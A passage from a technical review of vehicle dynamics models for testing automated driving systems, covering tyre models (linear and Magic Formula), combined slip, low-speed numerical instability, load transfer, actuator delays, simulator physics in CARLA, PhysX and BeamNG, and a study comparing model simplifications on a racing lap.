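*REFINE* (2022), a method for planning safe trajectories, uses a compact formula for the yaw rate in a steady bend:

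ω = δ vx / (l + Cus vx²)

Here l is the wheelbase and Cus is the understeer coefficient. For a linear tyre with a fixed stiffness, the balances above give Cus = (m / l)(lr / Kf − lf / Kr). The hatchback's coefficient is about 0.001 s²/m. At 3 m/s the understeer term adds 0.3% to the wheelbase, so the kinematic model is almost exact. At 20 m/s it adds 13%.

A negative coefficient means oversteer, and the denominator then reaches zero at some speed. Beyond that speed, even a small disturbance grows and the car spins unless the driver or ADS corrects it. Moving the hatchback's centre of mass back to the midpoint between the axles, without changing the stiffnesses, would put this speed at 33 m/s (117 km/h). An ADS tested only on the original car could face a very different control problem after someone loads the boot. The kinematic model cannot reproduce this instability because it includes neither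 the car's mass nor the position of its centre of mass.

The result also depends on how the stiffness changes with load. In CommonRoad's version, the stiffness rises in proportion to the load on the axle. If both axles have the same coefficient, as in the BMW's parameters, the car stays neutral in a steady bend wherever its centre of mass is, so the loaded boot would not change its balance. The stiffness of real tyres rises less than proportionally at high loads, so the choice of formula matters when a tester changes the vehicle's load.

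### The Magic Formula

The linear tyre model has no maximum force. A real tyre's force rises with slip angle, but each added degree adds less force as more of the rubber slides, until the force levels off and then falls slightly.

The usual way to describe this curve is the Magic Formula, which Hans Pacejka of Delft University of Technology developed by fitting measurements. It is "magic" because its structure has no particular physical basis. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) gives its basic version:

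y = D sin(C arctan(Bx − E(Bx − arctan(Bx))))

Here x is the slip and y is the size of the force, either in newtons or divided by the load on the tyre. For small slips, the arctangent and the sine are both nearly straight lines, so the force is about B × C × D × x, as in a linear tyre model. For large slips, the arctangent levels off, so the sine falls only partway from its peak.

- D is the peak force. Divided by the load, it normally lies between 0.7 and 1.3 on a dry road and can reach 2 for racing tyres.
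- C sets the shape of the curve, including how much force remains at large slips. Pacejka's recommended values are 1.3 for sideways force and 1.65 for braking and driving. With E below 1, the force eventually falls to 89% of its peak in the first case and 52% in the second.
- B stretches or squeezes the curve along the slip axis. Once C and D are fixed, it sets the initial stiffness.
- E changes the curve around the peak without changing the initial stiffness.

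Two further numbers can shift the curve to account for small asymmetries in the tyre.

The hatchback's front axle carries 8,800 N, so on the wet road, where the friction coefficient is 0.5, its tyres can produce a sideways force of at most 4,400 N. The table compares the linear tyre with a Magic Formula tyre that has the same initial stiffness, a peak of 4,400 N, C = 1.3 and E = 0.

| Front slip angle | Linear tyre | Magic Formula |
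|---|---|---|
| 1° | 2,250 N | 2,060 N |
| 2° | 4,500 N | 3,350 N |
| 4° | 9,000 N | 4,250 N |
| 8° | 18,000 N | 4,390 N |
| 20° | 45,000 N | 4,200 N |

The sideways force from the Magic Formula tyre peaks at 6.7°, so at 8° more steering reduces it. The linear tyre at 8° produces a sideways force greater than the weight of the whole car. If the ADS responds to a slide by steering more, the linear tyre gives it extra grip that a real car would not have.

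The bend from the previous example, still at 20 m/s with the wheels steered at 0.05 rad, gives four different results. The last column shows the distance the car moves sideways over 20 m once it has settled into the turn.

| Model | Radius | Sideways acceleration | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic, no friction limit | 58 m | 6.9 m/s² | 3.4 m |
| Dynamic, linear tyres | 66 m | 6.1 m/s² | 3.0 m |
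| Dynamic, Magic Formula, dry road | 68 m | 5.9 m/s² | 2.9 m |
| Dynamic, Magic Formula, wet road | 82 m | 4.9 m/s² | 2.4 m |

On the dry road, the two tyre models almost agree, even at 6 m/s². On the wet road, the linear tyre model puts the car 0.6 m too far into the bend and requires more acceleration than the road can provide. This is why Althoff and colleagues keep the friction-circle limit in their dynamic single-track model, which uses linear tyres. The limit stops the acceleration from exceeding what the grip allows, but the tyres' cornering stiffness still doesn't fall as they approach the limit.

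These results assume that water lowers the peak force but not the initial stiffness. The version that Aertssen and colleagues use allows this because it specifies the stiffness separately and calculates B from it. *Model- and Acceleration-based Pursuit Controller for High-Performance Autonomous Racing* (2022) instead multiplies the whole curve by the friction coefficient, so a slippery road also makes the tyre softer. f1tenth-gym-jax's *Dynamics*, the manual of a racing simulator, does the same with a linear tyre. Scaling the hatchback's linear tyres this way for the wet road widens its circle from 66 to 72 m, but the car still corners at 5.5 m/s², more than the wet road allows.

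Villanueva Domingo (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Modeling*, warns that tyre stiffness and friction are linked in reality, so models that treat them as independent can combine inconsistent values. Stiffness comes largely from the rubber, so leaving it unchanged on a wet road is probably more realistic than halving it. This is less clear on snow or gravel, because the surface itself can give way.

Finding the parameters is a more serious practical difficulty. Aertssen and colleagues' Nissan Leaf had Continental tyres at the front and Michelin tyres at the back, and each type needed its own set of parameters. Their formula also makes the stiffness and peak friction depend on the tyre load. The basic version does not, so Sagmeister and colleagues calculated its parameters at the median tyre load in their simulation.

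Engineers without a tyre test machine can estimate the curve from driving. For the pursuit controller, a small car was driven at a constant speed while the steering angle was slowly increased, and the axle forces were calculated from the measured acceleration. C and E were limited during the fit because the curve could otherwise fall back towards zero at large slip angles. Measurements that stop before the tyre slides leave the curve poorly known at these angles, which occur in an emergency swerve.

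### Braking and cornering on the same tyre

When a car brakes, its wheels turn slightly more slowly than they would if they rolled freely. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) defines this slip ratio as

κ = (ωw Rw − vx) / vx

where ωw is the wheel's rotation speed and Rw is its radius. A freely rolling wheel has a slip ratio of 0 and a locked one has a slip ratio of −1. The Magic Formula can turn this slip into a braking force in the same way as it turns the slip angle into a sideways force. But using it twice, once for each direction, would give the tyre its full grip in both at once, which violates the friction circle.

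Combined-slip models prevent this. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018), which describes a small vehicle that slides on dirt, first combines the two slips into a total:

s = √(sx² + sy²)

The Magic Formula converts this total into one friction force, which the model divides between the two directions in proportion to sx and sy.

This example uses a tyre with the hatchback's front stiffness on the dry road, and the same curve in both directions. A sideways slip of 0.05 (about 3°) gives a sideways force of 0.60 times the load. Adding a braking slip of 0.10 produces a braking force of 0.76 times the load, but reduces the sideways force to 0.38 times the load, a loss of more than a third at the same slip angle. If the wheel locks, the sideways force falls to about 0.04 times the load and the steering has almost no effect.

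Many dynamic single-track models leave out the effect of braking on the tyres' sideways grip. In CommonRoad's version, the braking acceleration is a direct input, and the tyre formula calculates only sideways forces. The friction circle caps the total of braking and cornering, but below that cap, braking does not reduce sideways grip as it does in a combined-slip model. When the ego vehicle brakes and swerves around the standing car at the same time, the simulated car may therefore stay on a path that a real car would leave.

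*Dynamic Models*, the manual of another driving simulator, Gym-Khana, lists both types. One single-track model uses the Magic Formula only for sideways force and has seven state variables. Another, for drifting, also includes braking and driving slip, and needs two more state variables to track the rotation of the front and rear wheels. *Track-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Drifting with Minimum-Lap-Time Planning* (2026) also uses combined slip, because a drifting car's tyres slide lengthwise and sideways at once.

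In Althoff and colleagues' multi-body model of a rear-wheel-drive BMW, accelerating at 0.63 g in a bend produced power oversteer. The rear tyres had to drive the car as well as hold it in the bend, so they had less grip left to stop the back from swinging out.

### Why the formulas fail near standstill

The slip angle and the slip ratio are both calculated by dividing by the car's forward velocity. This means dividing by zero at a standstill, and at very low speeds a tiny sideways movement produces a huge force.

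Suppose the hatchback is creeping forward at 0.1 m/s and a small numerical error gives it a sideways velocity of 1 cm/s. Its slip angle is then 5.7°, and the linear tyres push it back with 21,000 N. In a time step of 0.01 s, this force changes the sideways velocity by 15 cm/s, so the car ends up moving sideways at 14 cm/s in the opposite direction. The next step produces a larger force the other way, and the computed motion soon becomes meaningless. The Magic Formula limits the force, but on the dry road the first step would still reverse the sideways velocity to about 7 cm/s, so the car would shake instead of stopping. Zhan, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *An Explicit Discrete-Time Dynamic Vehicle Model with Assured Numerical Stability*, make the general point that the problem lies in the slip calculation, so a different tyre formula does not remove it.

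The speed below which the simulation becomes unstable depends on the time step. With Euler's method, linear tyres and a step of 0.01 s, the simulated hatchback is unstable below about 1.4 m/s. With a step of 0.1 s, it is unstable below about 13 m/s (47 km/h), which includes ordinary city speeds. Ge and colleagues tested three step lengths at 8 m/s and found that Euler's method broke down as the step grew.

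The most common remedy is to switch to the kinematic model, which has no slip to calculate. Althoff (2019) does this below 0.1 m/s in the code for CommonRoad's dynamic single-track model. The simulator f1tenth-gym-jax switches below 1.5 m/s, or can blend the two models around 0.55 m/s to avoid an abrupt change. REFINE instead switches to the steady-bend formula above, which keeps the understeer term. Outside simulators, *Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.vehicle_model*, from the openpilot driver-assistance software, uses the kinematic model at low speed for the same reason.

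A test by Ge and colleagues suggests that these thresholds are low enough to lose little accuracy. They applied a sudden steering input at speeds from 1 to 10 m/s and compared four seconds of motion from a kinematic model and a dynamic model with linear tyres against a detailed model in CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator. The kinematic model was slightly more accurate up to 3 m/s, and the dynamic model was more accurate from 4 m/s. At 8 m/s, the dynamic model's error was 1.83 m, compared with 3.62 m for the kinematic model. The benchmark was itself a simulation, and the two models used different time-stepping methods, so the exact crossover speed may not apply to other cars.

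The switch can introduce errors. CommonRoad's kinematic model refers to the rear axle and its dynamic model to the centre of mass. Another user pointed out in Feri's forum thread, *Error in kinematic model description*, that switching models therefore suddenly changes which point the position coordinates describe. For the BMW, the two points are 1.42 m apart. Gym-Khana avoids this problem by including a second kinematic model that refers to the centre of mass. Althoff's 2019 correction fixed a different mistake in the same low-speed code, which had multiplied by the wheelbase instead of dividing by it. Such errors are easy to miss because the code runs only in the last moments before a stop, but what happens then can determine whether the ego vehicle touches the standing car.

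CarSim takes a different approach, which Zhan and colleagues describe. It sets a minimum for the speed in the denominator and replaces the immediate slip angle with one that builds up as the tyre rolls:

dq/dt = (vs − q |vr|) / L

Here q is the tangent of the delayed slip angle, vs and vr are the tyre's sideways and rolling velocities, and L is a constant called the relaxation length. At a steady speed, q settles at vs / vr, the same value as before, but this equation never divides by the speed. The delay is also realistic, because a tyre has to roll a short distance, typically a few tenths of a metre, before its sideways force builds up.

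Ge and colleagues, and later Zhan and colleagues, instead changed how the model advances in time. They calculate the tyre force from the unknown sideways velocity at the end of the time step, then solve the equation for that velocity. This reduces any force that would push the car too far within the same step, and speed is no longer the only term in the denominator. The model therefore stays stable down to a standstill, even with a step of 0.1 s. But the equation has a simple solution only for linear tyres, so the method does not suit a hard swerve on a wet road.

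### The CommonRoad comparison

Althoff and colleagues ran three of their models through the same left-hand curve with the parameters of a BMW 320i. Each run started at 15 m/s and lasted 1 s. The kinematic single-track model turned most tightly, the dynamic single-track model ran a little wider, and the multi-body model ran wider still.

They attribute the first difference to tyre slip, but the BMW's parameters allow a more precise explanation. Both axles have the same stiffness coefficient, so at a constant speed the dynamic model is neutral and would eventually settle into a circle with the same radius as the kinematic model's. It runs wider in the first second because the tyre forces need time to rotate the car. At 15 m/s, the yaw rate lags behind the kinematic value by about 0.07 s, during which the car travels about 1 m. A car with understeer, such as the hatchback, would have this delay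 and also settle into a wider circle.

The second difference arises because the multi-body model's tyres lose stiffness at larger slip angles. They follow a detailed version of the Magic Formula, so this loss begins well before the car reaches the friction-circle limit, which is 11.5 m/s² for the BMW. The single-track model's linear tyres keep their full stiffness up to that limit. In the runs, the multi-body car also developed a larger slip angle, as expected if its tyres were losing stiffness.

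The multi-body model also has suspension and a separate load on each wheel, so the comparison cannot show how much of the second difference is due to the tyres alone. A tester could isolate the tyres' contribution by fitting the single-track model with Magic Formula tyres and repeating the run. The comparison also did not include a real BMW, so it shows which models turn more tightly but not which are more accurate.

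## Adding load transfer, suspension, actuators and deformable structure

A single-track model merges the two wheels of each axle into one and keeps the body level. A multi-body model separates the wheels and puts the body on springs. The car can then pitch and roll, and each tyre has its own load, slip and force. Many multi-body models also include the delay between a command and the movement of the steering or brakes.

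### The parts of a multi-body model

The sprung mass is everything the springs carry, mainly the body, the engine and the passengers. The unsprung masses are the wheels, the brakes and the other parts between the springs and the road. They are much lighter than the body and follow bumps more closely.

CommonRoad's multi-body model has one unsprung mass for each axle. Sagmeister and colleagues started from that model but gave each wheel its own unsprung mass, because their race car has independent suspension on all four wheels. Their model has fourteen degrees of freedom.

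The spin of each wheel follows its own equation:

Iw ω̇w = Tdrive − Tbrake − Rw Fx

Here Iw is the wheel's inertia, ωw its rotation speed and Rw its radius. The two T terms are the torques from the engine and the brake, and Fx is the tyre's forward force on the car. During braking Fx is negative, so the road keeps the wheel turning while the brake slows it.

A wheel locks if the brake torque exceeds the maximum torque that friction with the road can exert on it. Suppose a front wheel of the ego vehicle has a radius of 0.3 m and an inertia of 1 kg m², and carries a load of 4,800 N. The wet road can exert a friction force of at most 2,400 N on the tyre, which is a torque of 720 N m. If the brake torque is 1,000 N m, the remaining 280 N m stops the wheel in about a quarter of a second, while the car is still moving at almost 19 m/s. A model that takes the braking acceleration as a direct input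 cannot simulate this locking because it does not represent the wheel's rotation.

### Load transfer

The tyres brake the car at road level, but the car's centre of mass is higher up. The braking force therefore tends to tip the car forwards, with a moment of m a h, where a is the deceleration and h is the height of the centre of mass. The road stops the car from tipping by pushing harder on the front wheels and less hard on the rear ones. If the load on the front axle rises by ΔF and the load on the rear axle falls by the same amount, the balancing moment is ΔF × l, where l is the wheelbase. The load transfer is therefore:

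ΔF = m a h / l

Suppose the ego vehicle has a wheelbase of 2.7 m, a centre of mass 0.55 m above the road, and 55% of its weight on the front axle at rest. Braking at the wet road's limit of 4.9 m/s² moves about 1,500 N of load (1,500 × 4.9 × 0.55 / 2.7) from the rear axle to the front.

| | Front axle | Rear axle |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 8,090 N | 6,620 N |
| Full braking, wet road | 9,590 N | 5,120 N |
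| Full braking, dry road | 10,790 N | 3,920 N |

Load transfer does not change the total load on the tyres. If each tyre's grip is proportional to its load, and the brakes divide their force in the same proportion, the car still brakes at 4.9 m/s² and hits the standing car at 7.5 m/s.

Suppose instead that the brakes always put 73% of their force on the front axle, which is the ideal share on the dry road. On the wet road less load moves forwards, so the ideal share is only 65%. The front wheels reach their limit when the car is braking at 4.3 m/s², while the rear tyres still have unused grip. If the ADS holds the brakes at that point, the impact speed rises to 10 m/s. Antilock brakes that control each axle separately can recover most of this loss, but then the simulator has to include them.

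CommonRoad's dynamic single-track model already represents load transfer between the front and rear axles, but it cannot represent the sideways load transfer that happens in a bend. The formula for sideways transfer is the same, with the sideways acceleration in place of a and the track width, the distance between the left and right wheels, in place of l. With a track width of 1.55 m, a bend at 4.9 m/s² moves about 2,600 N from the inner wheels to the outer ones.

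Load transfer usually reduces total grip, because a tyre's friction coefficient tends to fall as its load rises. For example, two tyres that each carry 4,000 N with a coefficient of 0.90 can together produce 7,200 N of grip. If the coefficient falls by 0.02 for every extra 1,000 N of load, moving 2,000 N from one tyre to the other reduces the total to 7,040 N. The loss is small, but it can determine which end of the car slides first if one axle takes more of the transfer than the other.

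Load transfer also determines when a vehicle tips over. The inner wheels leave the road when half the vehicle's weight has shifted to the outer wheels, at a sideways acceleration of about g × w / (2h), where w is the track width and h is the height of the centre of mass. For the ego vehicle this is 13.8 m/s², well above the dry road's limit of 8.8 m/s², so it slides first. A loaded van with a track width of 1.6 m and a centre of mass at 0.9 m could lift its inner wheels at 8.7 m/s², just before it slides. A single-track model has no inner wheels, so it would miss the lift and simulate an ordinary hard bend.

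### Springs, dampers and anti-roll bars

The load-transfer formula gives the loads after the body has settled. The suspension determines how the car gets there. In the model of Sagmeister and colleagues, the force between the body and each wheel has four parts:

- The spring force is proportional to how far the suspension has moved.
- The damper force is proportional to how fast it is moving, which stops the body from bouncing.
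- The anti-roll bar links the left and right wheels of an axle. Its force is proportional to the difference between their suspension travel, so it resists roll but not pitch.
- The axle force comes from the suspension's linkages, which pass part of each tyre's force directly to the body without compressing the spring.

The tyre acts as another spring between the wheel and the road, and its compression gives the load that the tyre formula needs.

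Softer springs let the body tilt further but do not change the total load transfer in steady braking, apart from the effect of small shifts in the centre of mass. If each spring on the ego vehicle has a stiffness of 25,000 N/m, wet-road braking lowers the front by 30 mm and raises the rear by the same amount. This ignores the axle force, which reduces the movement. The body pitches forwards by 1.3°, so a camera fixed to it points 0.8 m lower at a distance of 35 m. An ADS that estimates distance from how high an object appears in the image could misjudge the gap unless it corrects for pitch. A tester can't find this fault with a vehicle model that stays level.

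In a bend, the stiffness of the springs and anti-roll bars also determines how the two axles share the sideways load transfer. Stiffening the front bar moves more of the load transfer to the front tyres, which lose some grip, so the car understeers more. One incorrect bar stiffness can therefore give a multi-body model the wrong handling balance, a risk that the kinematic and single-track models avoid because they need no suspension data.

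### Delays in the steering and brakes

An actuator usually responds late in two ways. During the dead time, nothing happens. After that, the actuator moves towards the requested value, quickly at first and then more slowly. Sagmeister and colleagues model the steering with both effects, which in equation form is:

τ δ̇ = δcmd(t − T) − δ

Here δcmd is the requested steering angle, T is the dead time, and τ is the time constant. After a sudden change in the requested angle, the actuator completes 63% of the change in the first τ seconds after the dead time ends.

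With an illustrative brake dead time of 0.3 s, the ego vehicle travels 6 m at 20 m/s before it starts to slow, which leaves 29 m for braking. On the wet road, its speed at contact is √(400 − 2 × 4.9 × 29), or about 10.7 m/s, compared with 7.5 m/s without the delay. This doubles its kinetic energy at contact. A dead time of 0.1 s followed by a time constant of 0.2 s gives almost the same impact speed, so for a long stop the total delay matters more than how the braking force builds up.

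On the dry road, the ego vehicle still stops with 6.3 m to spare, so it still passes. But the delay raises the minimum friction coefficient for a pass from 0.58 to 0.70. On any road with friction between those values, the delay changes the result from pass to fail.

The same delay in the steering leaves more room. A swerve around the standing car that uses all the wet road's grip takes 26 m, or about 32 m with the delay, and 35 m is available. In a closed loop, however, steering delay can cause overcorrection. If the car has not yet turned, the controller may command more steering, then have to correct in the other direction when the first command takes effect. A controller that steers smoothly on a model without delay can therefore make a real car weave.

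Musiu, Iacovacci and colleagues (2026), in *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing*, estimated actuator models from a race car's recorded commands and responses, and found that dead time was the most significant part. They also added a delay to the throttle to imitate the time a turbocharged engine takes to build up power. This was only an approximation, and in one bend the simulated engine still responded earlier than the real one, so the back of the simulated car started to slide slightly too soon.

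Their brake model also tracks disc temperature, because cold discs grip the pads less. With cold brakes, the model overestimated the surface temperature during the first two hard stops, then followed the measurements more closely once the brakes had warmed up.

### Sagmeister and colleagues' experiment

Each of these additions needs more data and more work, so testers need to know which ones change the result. Sagmeister and colleagues measured their effects with a controller in the loop. Their reference was the fastest driverless lap by the Technical University of Munich's racing team at Monza in June 2023. The car, a Dallara AV-21, reached 267 km/h and sideways accelerations of up to 15 m/s². Downforce gave its tyres extra grip at high speed.

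In simulation, they ran the team's driving software with the settings it had used on the track. They bypassed the planner and replayed its recorded target paths, so the controller had the same task as in the real lap. Then they changed only the vehicle model. Identical runs gave different results because the software's modules run in parallel without a fixed order and the controller's solver is not deterministic, so they ran each model 30 times on the original lap. The whole study took more than 550 runs.

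They first compared the car's largest distance from its target path during the lap. The last column shows how far each model's average was from the real car's value.

| Model | Change from the full model | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full multi-body model | None | About 0.1 m |
| Less downforce | 10% less | About 0.1 m |
| No actuator delay | Actuators follow commands perfectly and at once | About 0.1 m |
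| No load transfer | Centre of mass at road level | About 0.2 m |
| Basic Magic Formula | Four tyre parameters in each direction | 0.3 to 0.4 m |
| Linear tyres | Same initial stiffness but no maximum force | 0.3 to 0.4 m |
| Single-track | No load transfer and no distance between left and right wheels | 0.3 to 0.4 m |

A miss of 0.3 to 0.4 m was more than 40% of the real value. An eighth model had 10% less tyre grip and stiffness, and its results varied more from run to run. The other seven models tended to underestimate the largest error, so tests that use them could give false confidence.

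The largest error always occurred at the same place on the track. Sagmeister and colleagues suspect a local disturbance that the simulator lacked, such as wind or a dirty surface. When they adjusted the full model to reduce this error, it became disproportionately worse over the rest of the lap.

Because a maximum describes only one moment, they also compared the models over the whole lap, with a measure that they call disparity:

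D = (1 / smax) ∫ (d − dref)² |dref| ds

Here s is the distance along the lap, smax is the lap's length, and d and dref are the sideways errors of the simulated car and the reference car at that point. The formula squares the difference between d and dref and gives more weight to places where the reference car was far from its path.

By this measure, linear tyres were again the worst, with three times the disparity of the full model. The single-track model and the basic Magic Formula had disparities more than 75% above the full model's. But the model without load transfer had an average disparity about 9% below the full model's, even though it had missed the largest error by twice as much as the full model had. It is therefore unclear, for this car and lap, whether modelling load transfer made the simulation more accurate.

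In a second experiment, they scaled the speed of the whole lap up and down, which changed the sideways acceleration with the square of the speed. No real car had driven these laps, so they used the full model as the reference. Most simplifications mattered much more near the limit of grip, but there were exceptions relevant to testing ordinary driving. Leaving out the actuator delay had about the same effect at all but the highest accelerations, and the single-track model and the basic Magic Formula were no closer to the full model at low accelerations than at high ones.

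Near the limit, the 10% reduction in grip and stiffness had a disparity more than 18 times that of any simplification. At low accelerations, it made less difference than any of the simplifications. Because disparity squares the differences, the factor of 18 corresponds to a typical difference in metres only about four times as large.

The braking example also takes the tyres to their grip limit. If the wet road's friction coefficient is 0.45 instead of 0.5, the point-mass calculation gives an impact at 9.5 m/s instead of 7.5 m/s. A 10% error in the friction coefficient therefore changes the predicted impact speed by 2 m/s, before any error from the vehicle model.

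Sagmeister and colleagues advise against using single-track models or linear tyre models to fully evaluate a controller. They accept the basic Magic Formula when better tyre data are missing. For hard driving, they recommend a simple load transfer model that omits detailed suspension geometry. They also recommend including actuator delays in every closed-loop simulation, since even simple delay models helped. *DynLimit* goes further and treats declaring the vehicle, actuator and simulation settings as part of the measurement.

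### How far the results apply to road cars

The most serious weakness is that Sagmeister and colleagues used the same lap for both fitting and comparison. They tuned the full model's tyres and suspension to the recorded behaviour, so its small error is not independent evidence of accuracy. The simplified models used parameters that suited the full model, or values calculated from them. A linear tyre or single-track model might have matched the lap more closely if it had been fitted separately. The comparison also relies on a single real lap, while the simulated results varied between runs.

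Musiu and colleagues object that the comparison covers only the controller's sideways error and does not directly show that the simulated car moved like the real one. A controller can hide a faulty vehicle model by correcting for its errors. The controller in the study is unusually good at this because it allows for disturbances and for errors in its own vehicle model, so a simpler controller could have produced larger differences between the models.

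The car is also unusually stiff, so its body hardly pitches or rolls, and suspension probably matters more on a soft family car or a tall van. Sagmeister and colleagues expect broadly similar trends for other vehicles, but their results give a reason to doubt this for the single-track model. That model differs from the one without load transfer only in having no track width, the distance between the left and right wheels, yet it did far worse. The car's locked rear axle, which makes both rear wheels turn at the same speed, probably explains part of this gap. In a bend the outer wheel has further to go, so the two tyres slip in opposite directions and resist the turn. A model with no track width cannot reproduce this effect. Most road cars have a differential that lets the wheels turn at different speeds, so a single-track model may suit them better than this one.

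Finally, the study measured how well a car followed a path, but it did not include an emergency stop. Leaving out the actuator delay barely changed the largest sideways error at Monza, but in the braking example a 0.3 s delay adds 3.2 m/s to the impact speed.

The evidence most strongly supports modelling the tyres accurately before refining the suspension. It provides much weaker support for ranking models for ordinary road tests.

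### Cars in game engines

Many driving simulators run on game engines, which come with their own vehicle physics. NVIDIA's *Vehicles*, the manual for the vehicle part of the physics engine PhysX, describes an update that works roughly as follows.

1. The program searches downwards from each wheel's highest possible position to find the road.
2. It calculates how far the spring must compress to put the wheel on the road, and from this the suspension force.
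3. The suspension force gives the load on the tyre. The program combines this with the friction, the steering angle and the wheel's rotation to get the tyre force.
4. It adds up the forces from all the wheels, applies them to a single rigid body and moves that body forward in time.

Such a car has load transfer, pitch, roll and wheel spin, so it is much more detailed than a single-track model. The main simplification is in the second step, where the wheel has no vertical motion of its own and simply follows the road surface. Maul, Mueller and colleagues describe in *Soft-body Simulation and Procedural Generation* how the wheel can jump instantly from the road to the top of a kerb. With a 10 cm kerb and a spring of 25,000 N/m, the load on that wheel would rise by 2,500 N in a single update. A real tyre would deform, and the wheel would take time to rise.

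Tyre formulas work poorly near standstill, so PhysX also replaces a tyre's force with a constraint that brings the car smoothly to rest once the tyre has been slow enough for long enough. The last few centimetres of a stop then depend on this constraint and not on the tyre model. An engineer can also run the suspension and tyres at a shorter time step than the rest of the car to keep the calculation stable.

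Two studies that both used CARLA may have used different vehicle physics, because the physics engine depends on the version. Zhu and colleagues note that the versions built on Unreal Engine 4 use PhysX. CARLA's *Release 0.10.0* (2024) moved to Unreal Engine 5.5 and switched all its vehicles to a newer physics engine called Chaos. The current version, CARLA 1.0, uses Unreal Engine 5.8, and CARLA's guide to adding vehicles, *Content authoring*, uses Chaos wheels for each car. The Unreal Engine 4 line continued in parallel, and *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) announced upgrades for Unreal Engine 4.26.

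Epic Games' *Chaos Vehicles* describes Chaos as a lightweight system that can search for the road under each wheel with a ray or a shape. According to Epic Games' *How to Set Up Vehicles in Unreal Engine*, the user sets each wheel's radius, mass, suspension and brakes, and tunes most of the settings by watching how the car drives.

CARLA's guide suggests a centre of mass height of 50 cm for a normal car, to be adjusted if the car behaves strangely, for example by rolling too easily in bends. Raising the height to 60 cm increases the load transfer by a fifth. The guide also sets a friction multiplier of 3.5 for every wheel and keeps the default brake torque unless the user has better figures. Because the multiplier is not the road's friction coefficient, a tester who wants a wet road with a coefficient of 0.5 should brake the simulated car hard and check that it slows at about 4.9 m/s².

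These defaults are reasonable for making a car look right. Given the Monza results, testers studying emergency manoeuvres should measure the simulated car's grip before worrying about its suspension.

A tester can also replace CARLA's vehicle physics. *R-CARLA* (2025), a version for racing, lets an external model calculate the motion and sends only the new position and orientation back to CARLA, which then produces the images and other sensor data. CARLA's *Chrono Integration* connects the simulator to Chrono, an open-source physics engine with detailed vehicle models. It needs separate files for the vehicle, the tyres and the powertrain. It does not support collisions, so the ego vehicle returns to CARLA's default physics if it hits something. In the braking example, Chrono would therefore determine the impact speed, and CARLA's default physics would determine what happens in the crash.

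Game-engine physics is fast enough to simulate one detailed scene but slow for mass testing. Zhu and colleagues note that CARLA simulates one scene at a time and depends on the CPU. They contrast this with GPUDrive, which runs many scenes on a GPU and computes more than a million steps per second, but uses a kinematic model.

### Soft-body cars

All the models so far keep the body rigid, unlike BeamNG's cars of nodes and beams. The beams have no mass, and Maul and colleagues give the force in a basic one as:

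F = −kx − cẋ

Here x is how far the beam has stretched or shortened, k is its stiffness, and c is its damping. A beam deforms permanently past one threshold and breaks past a higher one. Some special beams change their stiffness and damping to act as suspension, while others resist stretching more than compression, like the sidewall of a tyre. BeamNG calculates the engine and drivetrain without nodes and beams, then passes their torque to the wheels.

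One of its cars has 714 nodes, 4,479 beams and 976 triangles, which form surfaces for air pressure and collisions. Each node can move in three directions, so the car has 2,142 degrees of freedom, compared with fourteen for the race-car model. Roll angle and load transfer emerge from the movement of the nodes and do not appear in any of the program's equations.

A flat tyre shows the advantage of this approach. Maul and colleagues let the air out of one tyre at a time while the simulated car drove along a straight road with the steering fixed. How the car left its original path depended on which tyre was flat. In a rigid-body simulator, an engineer would have to change the wheel model and the friction by hand to imitate each case.

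Stiff springs between light nodes need a very short time step. A 2 kg node on a spring of 4 million N/m would vibrate about 225 times per second, and the simulator has to update it several times per vibration. BeamNG updates its physics up to 2,000 times per second, which is a time step of 0.5 ms.

The computing time is lower than one would expect from these numbers. On an ordinary four-core computer, BeamNG simulated one soft-body car at about five times real-time speed and four cars at almost four times. Sagmeister and colleagues' race-car model also ran at about five times real-time speed, and Musiu and colleagues' model at almost three times. We can't rank the models by these speeds because the computers and surrounding software differed, but a soft-body model does not have to be much slower than a detailed rigid-body one.

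The larger drawback of soft-body simulation is the work of building and checking the car. An engineer can put a measured cornering stiffness directly into a single-track model. In a soft-body car, the cornering stiffness results from many beams and the friction of the tyre's nodes, so the engineer has to adjust these, drive the simulated car and measure the result. Maul and colleagues, most of whom worked for BeamNG, describe soft-body simulation as more accurate than rigid-body simulation, but they do not compare their car's handling with that of a real car, so they do not show that the added detail makes the handling more accurate.

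They recommend soft bodies for crashes and other extreme situations, and rigid bodies for scenes with a lot of traffic. BeamNG also reports a study of racetrack barriers that compared its method with physical crash tests and finite-element simulation. Finite-element simulation calculates the stress inside small blocks of material and is usually too slow to run in real time. The study found BeamNG's method promising as a complement to finite elements. This result is encouraging for simulating crashes into barriers, but the study did not test how a car brakes or steers.

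In the braking example, the soft body adds little until the cars touch. The impact speed depends mainly on the grip and the brake delay, and a much simpler model can represent both if the tester knows their values.

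## Forces from the road, the slope and the air

Braking and steering forces act on a car through its tyres, and the road surface limits how large those forces can be. Gravity and the air also push on the car, and a simulator has to add these forces because the ADS does not command them. In the wet braking example, a gentle downhill slope alone raises the impact speed from 7.5 to 9.6 m/s.

### How a simulator applies an outside force

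At each time step, the simulator adds the outside force to the tyre forces and divides the total by the car's mass to get the acceleration. If the force's line of action misses the centre of mass, it also turns the car. Suppose a force has a forward part X and a leftward part Y, and acts at a point x metres ahead of the centre of mass and y metres to its left. Its yaw moment is:

M = x Y − y X

A positive yaw moment M turns the car to the left. The simulator divides M by the yaw inertia Iz and adds the result to the equation for ω̇. A sideways push of 1,000 N produces no yaw moment if it acts at the centre of mass, but 500 N m if it acts half a metre further forward.

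The vehicle model determines which of these effects the simulated car can show.

| Model | Response to an outside force |
|---|---|
| Point mass | Changes speed and direction of travel, but has no heading to turn |
| Kinematic single-track | Speeds up or slows down, but cannot drift sideways or turn without steering |
| Dynamic single-track | Also drifts sideways and yaws |
| Multi-body | Also pitches and rolls, and can have different grip under each wheel |
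| Soft-body | Takes the force on individual nodes and surfaces |

Engineers sometimes use the same mechanism to make up for something the vehicle model leaves out. Zhu and colleagues' simulated car lacks proper slip-angle forces, so they apply an external force that opposes any sideways motion and an external moment that opposes any rotation. They fitted the strength of both to a more detailed car model and do not change it with the road surface. The force and moment therefore resist a slide as strongly on a wet road as on a dry one, which probably makes the slide too easy to control.

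### Slopes and banked roads

On a slope at angle θ, gravity pulls the car along the road with a force of

F = m g sin θ

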